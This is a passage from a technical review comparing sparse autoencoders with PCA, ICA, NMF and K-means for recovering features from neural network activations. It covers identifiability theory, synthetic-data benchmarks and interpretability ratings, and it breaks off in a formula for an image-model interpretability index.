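Sparse dictionary learning, the problem that SAEs solve approximately, puts no limit on the number of features but assumes that at most k are active at once. Recovering the features requires that each activation have only one sparse code in the true dictionary and that the data determine that dictionary.

The weakest condition for unique codes uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its components that are linearly dependent. Codes with at most k non-zero weights are unique if the spark exceeds 2k. If two such codes produce the same activation, their difference has at most 2k non-zero weights and produces zero. Since any 2k components are linearly independent, the difference must be zero and the codes identical. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2, or 384 for GPT-2 Small. In the earlier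 example of three directions in a plane, the spark is 3, so only single features have unique codes.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) use this condition to explain why SAEs might work. They consider a classifier whose labels depend on sparse features only through a smaller number of linear measurements. If the network has at least as many dimensions as there are independent measurements, the best possible classifier computes a linear function of the features that preserves exactly what the measurements preserve. If the measurements have a spark above 2k, so does the part of the activations that the classifier uses, and sparse coding can in principle recover the features. But when Zhou and Klindt learned a dictionary without labels, recovery was imperfect even with one feature active at a time, and it got worse as more became active. They say the largest gap between their theory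 and real networks is the assumption that a true set of sparse features exists.

A high spark guarantees only that a unique sparse code exists, and finding it may take an impossibly long search. A stricter condition, which makes fast methods such as orthogonal matching pursuit exact, limits the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two components:

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This guarantee covers few realistic cases. The widest SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions. That many directions must have a coherence of at least about 0.036, so the guarantee holds for at most 14 active components. A single pair of directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 reduces the limit to one.

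A third condition, the restricted isometry property, covers larger k. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of non-zero weights and some small δ, so that every small group of components is nearly perpendicular. Random directions very probably satisfy it if d is at least a constant times k log(m/k). But the directions in a network aren't random, and checking a learned dictionary would mean testing every possible combination. Nelson and colleagues therefore test only combinations that arise from pairs of codes in the data. They also note a reason for doubt about trained SAEs, which often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, for which the absolute cosine similarity is close to 1.

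Their main theorem concerns two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution. If both have low reconstruction error and pass this weaker test, and the components occur in sufficiently varied combinations, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. Such agreement is necessary for recovering the true features but doesn't prove recovery, since two runs can make the same mistake.

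Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For example, if the dictionary has three directions in a plane and k is 2, a typical activation has several exact codes, so two encoders with the same dictionary may choose different ones.

### Nested features and the best dictionary

When features are nested, the dictionary with the lowest sparsity penalty differs from the true one. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. A token about a cat has the activation a, and one about a dog has a + b. With the true dictionary, the dog token needs two weights of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2λ. If the dictionary instead contains a and (a + b)/√2, the dog token needs one weight of 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. Its components represent "animal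 other than a dog" and "dog".

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives general conditions of this kind for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and the best possible codes. They imply that in an optimal dictionary, no component is active only when another is, as "dog" would be with "animal". The conditions also relate the angle θ between two components to their weights. When one component's weights are shifted to have mean zero and then scaled so that their minimum is −1, −cos θ must lie within the range they cover while the other component is off. If the directions nearly coincide, −cos θ is close to −1, so the two components must sometimes be off together.

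Independent sparse features meet these conditions. Mutually exclusive categories also meet them, whatever the angles between them, if each category is absent at least half the time. But meeting the conditions is necessary, not sufficient, so it doesn't show that the components are features of the network.

A wider dictionary doesn't solve the problem of nested features. Dorrell shows that the optimization problem has an equivalent convex form, in which every local optimum is global, once the dictionary has n(n + 1)/2 components for n activations. For a million activations, that is about 500 billion components. At that width, the best solution gives each separate ray of data its own component instead of finding shared features.

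Dorrell also found that trained SAEs met the conditions on their training datasets but increasingly failed them on datasets less similar to these. The network was the same in both cases, which suggests that the components depend partly on which features occur together in the training text.

### Between K-means and local PCA

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods by the function each uses to map an activation to its reconstruction. An SAE divides the space of activations into regions according to which latents are active. Within each region, the reconstruction is an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear map plus a constant, and this function changes from region to region.

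K-means also divides the space into regions, but returns the same centroid for every point in a region. An SAE generalises this by letting its output vary within a region, along as many directions as there are active latents, and by allowing more regions than components. K-means with 100 centroids has 100 regions, while a TopK SAE with 100 latents, two of them active at a time, can have up to 4,950.

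Budd and colleagues then find the piecewise affine map with the lowest error, given a penalty λ for every dimension it uses. Within each region, the best map starts from the mean, as K-means does, and adds the local principal components whose variance exceeds λ. SAEs generally can't match this error because all their regions share one dictionary, whereas local PCA chooses new directions in each region. But local PCA is harder to interpret, because the first weight in one region has no connection with the first weight in another. An SAE latent keeps the same direction everywhere, so a person can at least try to give it one label.

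As a check, they fitted TopK SAEs to 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAE's mean squared error was consistently lower than that of K-means and higher than that of K-means with one local principal component per cluster, which agrees with the theory. The test is very small, however, and measures only reconstruction. A method can reconstruct data better than K-means and still return directions that correspond to no feature.

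### The geometry that each encoder assumes

An SAE's encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which happens everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such a latent can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. In a TopK SAE, only the latents with the largest values stay active, so several boundaries enclose the region where a given latent is active. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it is less suited to concepts with different numbers of dimensions.

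A test of the flat-boundary limit used clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. Some clusters were far from the origin, where a line could separate them from the rest, and others were close to it, where no line could. Each latent was given an F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the concept it covers. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one.

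TopK SAEs failed on a different geometry, in which five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions that cluster varied along. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could adjust because they can use more latents for some inputs than for others.

Hindupur and colleagues designed another encoder, SpaDE, which measures distances to learned points, somewhat as K-means does. It isolated both kinds of cluster in the plane, but it too relies on an assumption, that distance separates the concepts.

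All these clusters are mutually exclusive, whereas the superposition hypothesis concerns features that add up within one activation. The results therefore don't show how often the mismatch occurs in practice. Some evidence suggests that it does occur in trained networks. On activations from the image model DINOv2, SpaDE's latents were the best match to single classes for all ten image classes tested.

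### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

In the three-direction example, an encoder with the right dictionary still returned wrong codes. The general theorem in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* covers every case in which there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. Without the offsets, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the encoder is right for every single feature and every pair. Make an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is the input that latent j receives when only feature i is present.
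2. The diagonal entries must equal the strengths of the features. The other entries must not be positive, or the ReLU would let false activations through.
3. When features i and j are both present, their rows add up. Latent i then receives the strength of feature i plus the entry in row j and column i. For the result to be right, that entry must be zero.
4. The same holds for every pair, so the table is diagonal and has rank m. But its rows are linear functions of d-dimensional activations, so its rank can be at most d. This is a contradiction, because m is greater than d.

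The theorem rules out an encoder that is exact for every sparse code. As *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* explains, an encoder may still find the right active features for most codes from a particular distribution, and earlier theorems prove this for encoders that start close enough to the true dictionary. The proof does not cover encoders with several layers or passes. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recommends such encoders but leaves open which sparse coding algorithms could handle tens of millions of components.

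PCA and ICA face a stricter limit because their encoders are linear. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to read every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy grows almost as k² with a single linear map, but roughly as k when solving for each sparse code.

How much the encoder gap matters depends on the trained SAE. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the encoder to orthogonal matching pursuit in an SAE where each latent connects to only seven coordinates. About 82% of the components they chose were the same, and recalculating the weights lowered the relative error by 0.024. That difference is small, but it may not be for standard SAEs,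 which have a different architecture.

The dictionary can be a larger problem than the encoder. In tests with known features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the dictionaries that SAEs had learned and replaced the encoders with an iterative solver. The solver recovered the features less well with these dictionaries than with one it had learned itself. The encoder may still be partly responsible, because its codes determine how the dictionary changes during training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes the two problems as coupled, since wrong codes lead to a worse dictionary, which in turn limits which codes are available.

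### Best solutions and trained solutions

Many of these guarantees describe a solution that training may never reach.

| Result | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PCA conditions | the global optimum | little, since the standard algorithm computes it directly |
| ICA conditions | the true sources, given unlimited data | whether FastICA converges to them |
| NMF conditions | exact factorisations | whether the updates reach one |
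| Spark result of Zhou and Klindt | the global optimum of a classifier | whether the classifier and the dictionary learning reach their optima |
| Conditions of Dorrell | every local optimum with the best possible codes | which optimum training finds, and the effect of the encoder |
| Agreement theorem of Nelson and colleagues | any two SAEs that meet its conditions | whether training produces such SAEs |

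Budd and colleagues come closest to a theorem about training itself. Their method alternates between improving the encoder and solving for the decoder exactly, which is a linear regression when the codes are fixed. If every encoder step were also exact and the parameters stayed bounded, the procedure would converge to a critical point, where the loss has no downward slope, though this need not be the global optimum. In practice they improve the encoder by gradient descent, which they state the theorem does not cover.

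Results from Nelson and colleagues suggest that it matters whether training finds the best solution. They gave their SAE a five-pass encoder, weights of either sign and a penalty for overlapping components. With these changes, separate runs agreed almost perfectly on artificial data without noise. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, adding the five-pass encoder lowered the reconstruction error but made both the dictionaries and the codes less consistent between runs. They conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the expressiveness of the encoder.

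### The argument from superposition

A common argument for SAEs is that if superposition holds, PCA must fail because it can return only a limited number of features, and SAEs must succeed because they don't have that limit.

PCA has at most d components in d dimensions, so if there are m individual features, it misses at least m − d of them. If GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, had 24,576 features at some layer, PCA would miss at least 23,808. It would miss more if the remaining feature directions overlapped, because at most one of two overlapping directions can be a PCA component. Standard ICA is also limited to d components, but K-means, semi-NMF and classical sparse coding can have more.

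PCA can preserve features without listing them individually. A full set of principal components loses no information, and a few of them may span a subspace that matters as a whole. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which language models represented the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Exchanging the contents of that subspace between inputs changed the models' answers. Both SAEs and PCA may break such a circle into pieces when they describe it through separate directions.

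The conclusion about SAEs requires more than superposition. Each feature must have a single direction, and the features must combine by addition, be sparse enough for how much they overlap, and not be nested. The encoder and training process must also come close enough to the best solution. Having more components than dimensions only gives an SAE room for the features. If the other premises are false, the SAE still returns a dictionary and a reconstruction, with no sign that anything is wrong.

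Existing proofs that SAEs recover the true features cover a narrow range of cases. Shi and colleagues report that in the settings Cui and colleagues analysed, the best SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Dorrell adds that the result applies to feature directions whose dot products with one another are never positive. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d such directions. For GPT-2 Small, that limit is 1,536, one sixteenth of the number of latents in the widest SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues.

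## Tests on synthetic data with known features

The proofs describe ideal solutions, so they don't show how much PCA, ICA or a trained SAE recovers in practice. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers can measure recovery directly only on artificial activations. They choose a set of feature directions, draw at random which features are present in each activation and how strongly, and add the scaled directions together. Each method receives only the sums, and the researchers compare its components with the directions they chose. As Shi and colleagues point out, these tests establish recovery only for data generated in the chosen way.

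### Scoring recovery

Most scores start from the cosine similarity between each true direction and the component closest to it. Researchers either average this over all features or count the features above a cutoff. The count can depend heavily on the cutoff. For example, a component halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them. At a cutoff of 0.7 it counts as recovering both, although it doesn't separate them, and at 0.8 it counts as recovering neither.

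In low-dimensional spaces, some matches also arise by chance. If the true features were spread evenly in 16 dimensions, nearly a quarter of them would have a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with at least one of 300 random directions. In 24 dimensions, the share would be below 2%.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) prevents double counting by averaging similarities over a one-to-one pairing of components with true features, chosen to make that average as high as possible. It also scores the codes by matching each latent to the true feature nearest to its direction and measuring how well the latent's activity predicts whether that feature is present. This gives an F1 score, which is high only if the latent has few false alarms and few misses. Other studies correlate a component's weights with the true strengths of a feature.

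Scoring directions and codes separately can miss a serious fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a control that illustrates this by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The set of directions and the activity of every latent are unchanged, but each latent now has the wrong direction. Only a score that requires the same latent to match in both direction and activity, as the F1 score does, would drop.

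### Seventy-five types of shopper

Kozaczuk and colleagues compared an SAE with PCA, FastICA, NMF and K-means encoding on the same synthetic data. They used a language model to generate 75 types of shopper, called modes, such as "Coffee Connoisseur" and "Birdwatcher", and gave each of 100,000 artificial users two to six modes with random weights. They then used another language model to generate a matching purchase history for each user. A history typically had about 55 orders, and 5% to 20% of the purchases were unrelated to the user's modes, to add noise.

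A text-embedding model turned each product name into a vector of 768 numbers, and each user's vector is the average over their purchases. This average is roughly a weighted sum of the typical vectors of the user's modes, and those typical vectors serve as the true directions. Projecting the vectors down to between 16 and 128 dimensions varied the difficulty. Below 75 dimensions there are more modes than dimensions, so the modes are in superposition.

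The SAE was the basic kind, with a ReLU, an L1 penalty and 300 latents. The researchers adjusted the penalty during training until L0 matched the average number of modes per user. K-means encoding had 75 components, while PCA, FastICA and NMF had 75 or the number of dimensions, whichever was smaller. The researchers also set small weights to zero so that L0 matched for every method except NMF, which did worse with this step.

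Counting a mode as recovered at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or higher, PCA recovered at most 9% of the modes at any dimension, as the theory predicts for overlapping directions. K-means encoding recovered about 80% at every dimension. The SAE matched K-means at 16 dimensions and did better as the dimension grew. At a stricter cutoff of 0.8, the SAE's recovery rose from 47% at 16 dimensions to 98% at 128, while K-means stayed between 69% and 74%. K-means was ahead up to 24 dimensions at this cutoff.

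K-means probably did this well because few modes were present at once. Users who share a dominant mode tend to fall into one cluster, and their other modes largely average out, so the centroid points roughly along the dominant mode. These clusters would not exist if every activation contained dozens of features of similar strength.

FastICA recovered fewer modes than the SAE at every dimension and at every cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8. From 48 dimensions upward, however, its codes matched the true mixtures more closely than the SAE's did, as measured by alignment, the cosine similarity between a user's true mode weights and the weights reconstructed from the code, averaged over users.

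NMF did worse than the other classical methods at every dimension, and the SAE recovered more modes than NMF at every dimension and cutoff. This may be partly because making the data non-negative meant adding the same vector to every embedding. Even a perfect factorisation of the shifted data would return each true direction with that vector added, so the components would point in the wrong directions unless someone subtracted the vector before scoring.

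Kozaczuk and colleagues then repeated the test on a transformer they trained to predict the next purchase in the same histories. They averaged its 256-dimensional activations for each user. These averages are only approximately sums of mode directions, because the network processes each purchase in the context of others.

| Method | Modes recovered (cosine 0.7) | Alignment with true weights | Median correlation of a component with its mode |
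|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 97% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| SAE, similar latents merged | 95% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| FastICA | 59% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| K-means encoding | 52% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| PCA | 0% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The SAE recovered 73 of the 75 modes from the trained network. On averaged product vectors of the same dimension, it had recovered all of them, FastICA 95% and K-means encoding 79%, so recovery fell far more for the classical methods than for the SAE on the trained network. On a smaller transformer with 64 dimensions, the SAE still recovered 71% of the modes and FastICA recovered none.

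The ranking is different in the last column of the table. A typical FastICA component followed its mode more closely than a typical SAE latent did, even after merging, because the SAE had split many modes among several latents. Someone who wants one component per concept might therefore prefer FastICA here, but the SAE would be the better choice for having every concept appear somewhere in the dictionary.

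The SAE's lead in alignment also changed with the number of modes, which the researchers varied from 15 to 75 by selecting users. With 20 modes, the SAE scored 0.683 and the best classical method scored 0.598, but with 50 modes the scores were 0.619 and 0.617. Across the full range, the SAE reached 73% to 75% of the best alignment possible with a linear readout.

### How far the test favours the SAE

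In the main comparison, the SAE had at least four times as many components as any of the classical methods. Of the classical methods, the researchers tested the effect of width only for K-means. With 512 components, K-means recovered more modes than the SAE in up to 48 dimensions. Chance explains some of this at 16 dimensions, where 512 random directions would match over a third of evenly spread features and 75 would match about 6%. Chance matches are negligible by 48 dimensions, so the wide K-means dictionary there contained more of the true directions than the SAE's did.

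From 32 dimensions upward, however, the codes of the wide K-means had lower alignment than those with 75 components. This is probably because K-means encoding measures each similarity separately and then keeps only about four components per user. With seven centroids for every mode, all four may belong to the user's strongest mode, which would leave the user's other modes out of the code. If so, the weakness is in the encoder rather than the dictionary. Kozaczuk and colleagues did not test this by combining the wide K-means dictionary with a proper sparse solver.

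The alignment score also does not penalize wide dictionaries for splitting a mode among several components. It uses the true weights to assign each component to a mode, then adds up all the components assigned to the same mode. A researcher without the true weights would have to discover which SAE latents belong together.

The setup also favors the SAE because the data consists of sparse, non-negative sums, as an SAE assumes, and because the researchers set the SAE's L0 to the true value. But the data suits ICA as well. The modes occur almost independently, which Kozaczuk and colleagues say matches ICA's objective. At 128 dimensions, ICA can also have a component for every mode, so superposition can't explain either FastICA's lower recovery or the SAE's success there.

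One control suggests that the SAE did learn something about the data. The researchers trained a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. It performed about as well as the normal SAE only in low dimensions, where any direction is already fairly close to one of 300 random ones.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results for SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations in which 20 features were present on average. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the true number of features and the average number present. A Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct activations from the first few latents alone as well as from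 the whole dictionary, so that general features come first.

In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in a hundred, to resemble the long tail of rare latents in SAEs trained on language models.

| SAE type | Recovery, equal frequencies | Recovery, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
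| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance did not reveal these failures. With equal frequencies, the three failing types explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a BatchTopK latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. With uneven frequencies, explained variance was about 71%.

Recovery is low with uneven frequencies partly because the recovery score gives rare features the same weight as common ones. According to Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs captured almost exclusively the most common features. If so, the frequencies imply that the 7% to 9% of features they recovered make up 50% to 60% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% make up about 99%. An SAE trained with a squared-error loss gains almost nothing from learning a feature that appears three times in a million activations. These SAEs would therefore describe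 a typical activation better than the recovery percentages suggest, but would be of little use for finding rare features.

That explanation doesn't work for equal frequencies, where the three types reconstructed two thirds of the variance with almost entirely wrong directions. This is possible because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. For any given activation, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, so it accounts for roughly 11% of the activation's squared length. Another direction can then account for about 11% of what remains, and so on. By this rough estimate, a thorough search through a completely random dictionary could explain around 90% of the squared length with 20 directions, the correct L0.

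Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average. Many of the features are correlated or nested. One of the five SAE types they tested uses matching pursuit, a step-by-step search of this kind, as its encoder. It explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, it explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The more powerful search was reducing the error by using accidental overlaps between features.

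When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations between features stronger, explained variance increased but F1 scores fell slightly, which fits earlier findings that SAEs combine correlated features into one latent. The best F1 score for any SAE in the main comparison was about 0.88, while a logistic regression trained with the true labels reached 0.97. The information was therefore available to a linear readout, but the SAEs failed to isolate it.

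Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found an even wider gap when testing the basic SAE on activations generated from 256 features in 64 dimensions. Across 200 SAEs trained in ten settings, the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the activations' squared length. But no SAE recovered the whole dictionary at a cutoff of 0.95, and in the best setting only 3.6% of the features had a match that close.

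The SAEs went wrong by activating too many latents. On average, four to eight features were present, depending on the setting, but between 75 and 123 latents were active. With more active latents than dimensions, an almost perfect reconstruction is no evidence that the learned directions are correct. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and neither did switching to the usual small random batches. In most settings, at least half of the feature pairs were nested. The best dictionary for a single nested pair is known to merge the two features, but none of the trained SAEs produced such a merged latent. Training had evidently not reached that optimum, which limits what the theory of nested features can predict.

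### Why the results can both hold

An SAE can recover 97% of the features in one study and 7% in another because the studies set very different tasks.

| Study | True features | Dimensions | Features present at once | SAE width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozaczuk and colleagues | 75 | 16 to 256 | 2 to 6 | 300 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | about 4 to 8 on average | 256 or 512 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | 3,200 |
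| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 on average | 4,096 |

One difference is that the shopper SAE had four latents for every true feature, so it could miss a feature with one latent and still find it with another. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had one latent per feature, so they could recover every feature only if each latent found a different one. Plascencia's results support the idea that spare latents help. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the median best cosine similarity from 0.57 to 0.71, and the share of features matched at the 0.95 cutoff from 0.1% to 3.6%, the highest in any setting. Tripling the sparsity penalty instead raised the median slightly more, but raised the share only to 0.5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a width below the number of features because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than features. If they are right,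 the spare latents in the shopper test make features easier to find than they would be in a language model.

The cutoff matters just as much. In Plascencia's best setting at the smaller width, the median best cosine similarity was 0.73, so more than half the features would count as recovered at the 0.7 cutoff Kozaczuk and colleagues used, but almost none do at 0.95. The cutoff explains only part of the difference in results, though. At 0.8, the shopper SAE found 98% of the modes in 128 dimensions, while BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200 features.

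The datasets also differ in how easy their features are to tell apart. Each mode belongs to about 5,000 of the 100,000 shoppers on average, and a shopper with one mode has only a few others. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, 20 random directions in 100 dimensions typically change a feature's reading by about 45% of its strength. They chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs on language models often have 32 latents per dimension. But random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, where they used 2,304 dimensions and an L0 of 160, the same calculation gives about 26%.

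Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can fail on data that meets its assumptions even when its explained variance looks respectable. Their percentages don't estimate how many features an SAE finds in a language model, because their test differs from the real case in two ways that have opposite effects. Its features are independent, which makes it easier because real features are correlated, but its low dimension makes it harder. Their argument that a more realistic test would only be harder accounts for the correlation but not the dimension.

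TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features from the same activations, so the data contain enough information for a sparse dictionary method to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of latents used for each individual activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions than the softer limits of the other types.

There is little reason to expect TopK SAEs to perform best in every setting. On Gemma 2 2B, a trained TopK SAE had no clear advantage over versions with partly random weights, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setting. Rankings of the other types also differ between studies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on their benchmark. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same benchmark with their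 own settings, Matryoshka came last of four types, with a mean best cosine similarity of 0.31 against 0.64 for TopK at an L0 of 20. The two studies used different scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK.

The two main experiments also have no SAE type in common, since Kozaczuk and colleagues used only the basic ReLU version. Korznikov and colleagues ran no classical methods, so their results can't show that PCA or ICA would have done better. With at most 100 components on their data, standard PCA and ICA could recover no more than about 3% of the 3,200 features, while the SAEs that recovered 7% to 9% found between 220 and 290.

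### When the features are not sparse

All these data sets were built from sparse features. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, tested a case where some of the known variables are almost never zero. The simulation has 100 hidden variables that represent regulatory programs in cells. Each cell type switches most of these programs off, and the rest determine the activity of 20,000 genes. Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the gene data to 150 numbers, then applied an SAE, PCA, ICA and singular value decomposition (SVD, a close relative of PCA) to the compressed vectors.

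| Known variable | SAE | PCA | SVD | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program strength after switching (zero about 70% of the time) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Original program strength (almost never zero) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The numbers are the highest correlations between a component and a variable. For the sparse variables, the SAE matched PCA, and Schuster reports no significant gain over the classical methods. For the dense variables, the SAE did worst and ICA did best. Switching a program off hides its strength, so the compressed vectors probably contain less information about the original strengths, but this affects all four methods.

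Schuster also varied the SAE settings in a smaller simulation with three hidden variables. The number of active latents depended strongly on both the learning rate and the sparsity setting. Basic SAEs with a width of 5 to 50 times the dimension had the best balance between recovering the variables and avoiding duplicates, while TopK SAEs had the worst. One reason may be that, with hundreds of latents, even a k of 5% of the width forces TopK to activate many more latents than there are variables.

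## Ratings of how interpretable the features are

The true features of a trained network are unknown, so researchers can't directly measure how well a method recovers them. Instead, they most often rate how well people, or programs standing in for people, can make sense of what activates a component. SAEs scored higher than PCA and ICA in such ratings on a small language model, but K-means scored higher than an SAE on an image model. More recently, researchers fixed problems with how ICA was fitted and found that most of its components had clear labels.

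### Three kinds of rating

The most direct method is to show people the inputs on which a component is most active and ask them for a label or category. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies this method to NMF components. The researchers reduced 8,100 components to 1,059 by clustering and showed crowd workers a grid of images for each. The workers judged whether the component reflected semantic content, visual properties, both or neither. The researchers planned for eight people to rate each component, but only 432 of the 570 participants passed an attention check.

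Auto-interpretation replaces the people with language models. One model writes a description of a component from examples, and another uses only the description to predict where the component will be active. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four versions:

- Simulation: the second model predicts the component's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the actual activations.
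- Detection: the model decides which passages of text activate the component.
- Fuzzing: the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- Purity: the model grades how well each passage fits the description, and the score is high if the strongest activations fall on the passages that fit.

SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, uses a form of detection. Its score is the share of new passages for which the model correctly predicts whether a latent is active (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

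For image models, a third option is to take the images that activate a component most strongly and have a program measure how similar they look. This needs neither labels nor descriptions.

### An auto-interpretation score, step by step

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simulation score that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. For one latent from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the procedure was as follows:

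1. Run Pythia-70M over 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. Record the latent's activation on every token and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, together with the activation of each token. GPT-4 described this latent as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".
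3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation of every token in ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. For this latent, it was 0.55.

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no relationship. The first five latents in this dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so even a successful dictionary contains many latents whose descriptions predict little.

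The correlation depends mainly on the strongest activations. Suppose a latent's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2. Predicting 0, 10, 0 and 0 misses the weak activation but still gives a correlation of 0.97, while predicting 0, 0, 0 and 10 misses the strong one and gives a correlation of −0.09.

### SAEs against PCA and ICA in a language model

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 components per method at each layer of Pythia-70M. They used activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in this model, and their SAEs had 1,024 latents. They compared the SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which take the place of neurons.

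In the early layers, SAE latents scored far higher than the components of any other method, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4, the fifth of six, ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE was barely ahead. ICA was the best of the alternatives overall. Individual coordinates did no better than random directions.

Cunningham and colleagues checked several ways in which the procedure might favour SAEs:

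- **Easy test fragments.** Half the test fragments contain very high activations and the rest mostly low ones, so even a vague description can tell them apart. With only random fragments, scores fell considerably, but the SAE still beat the alternatives, especially in the early layers.
- **Sparser activity.** A PCA component is active for every input on one side of a plane through the origin, whereas an SAE latent is usually active on far fewer. The researchers therefore limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active components per token as an SAE. This accounted for only a small part of the SAE's lead.
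- **Width.** SAEs with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as wider ones.

SAEs kept their higher scores even when they had no more components than dimensions. This matters for the argument from superposition, because the usual explanation for their advantage is that they can have extra components. Making the codes of PCA and ICA sparse after fitting didn't help much. SAEs seem to do better because they are trained to find directions that allow sparse codes.

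The comparison with ICA was less even than the one with PCA. PCA received as much data as the SAEs, which trained on 5 to 50 million activations. ICA received about 4 million because it converged slowly. It also ran on standard software that Liu and Han later found unreliable for language models.

The SAE's small lead in the last layer doesn't necessarily mean that its latents were worse there. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be more complex and that their effect on the output may explain them better than the input does, but GPT-4 saw only inputs. Language models of that time also had trouble recognising patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

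The results outside the residual stream were mixed. In the MLP layers, SAEs found many latents that were easier to interpret than the layers' neurons, but many other latents never activated. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score.

### K-means ahead of an SAE in an image model

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tested K-means, which Cunningham and colleagues didn't, and it did better than an SAE in their 2023 paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They studied an early layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on the 50,000 small pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. They averaged the layer's activations over all positions in each picture, which gave 256 numbers per picture.

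Their interpretability index for a direction u is the average similarity between the five pictures x₁, …, x₅ that activate it most strongly:

II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over all pairs

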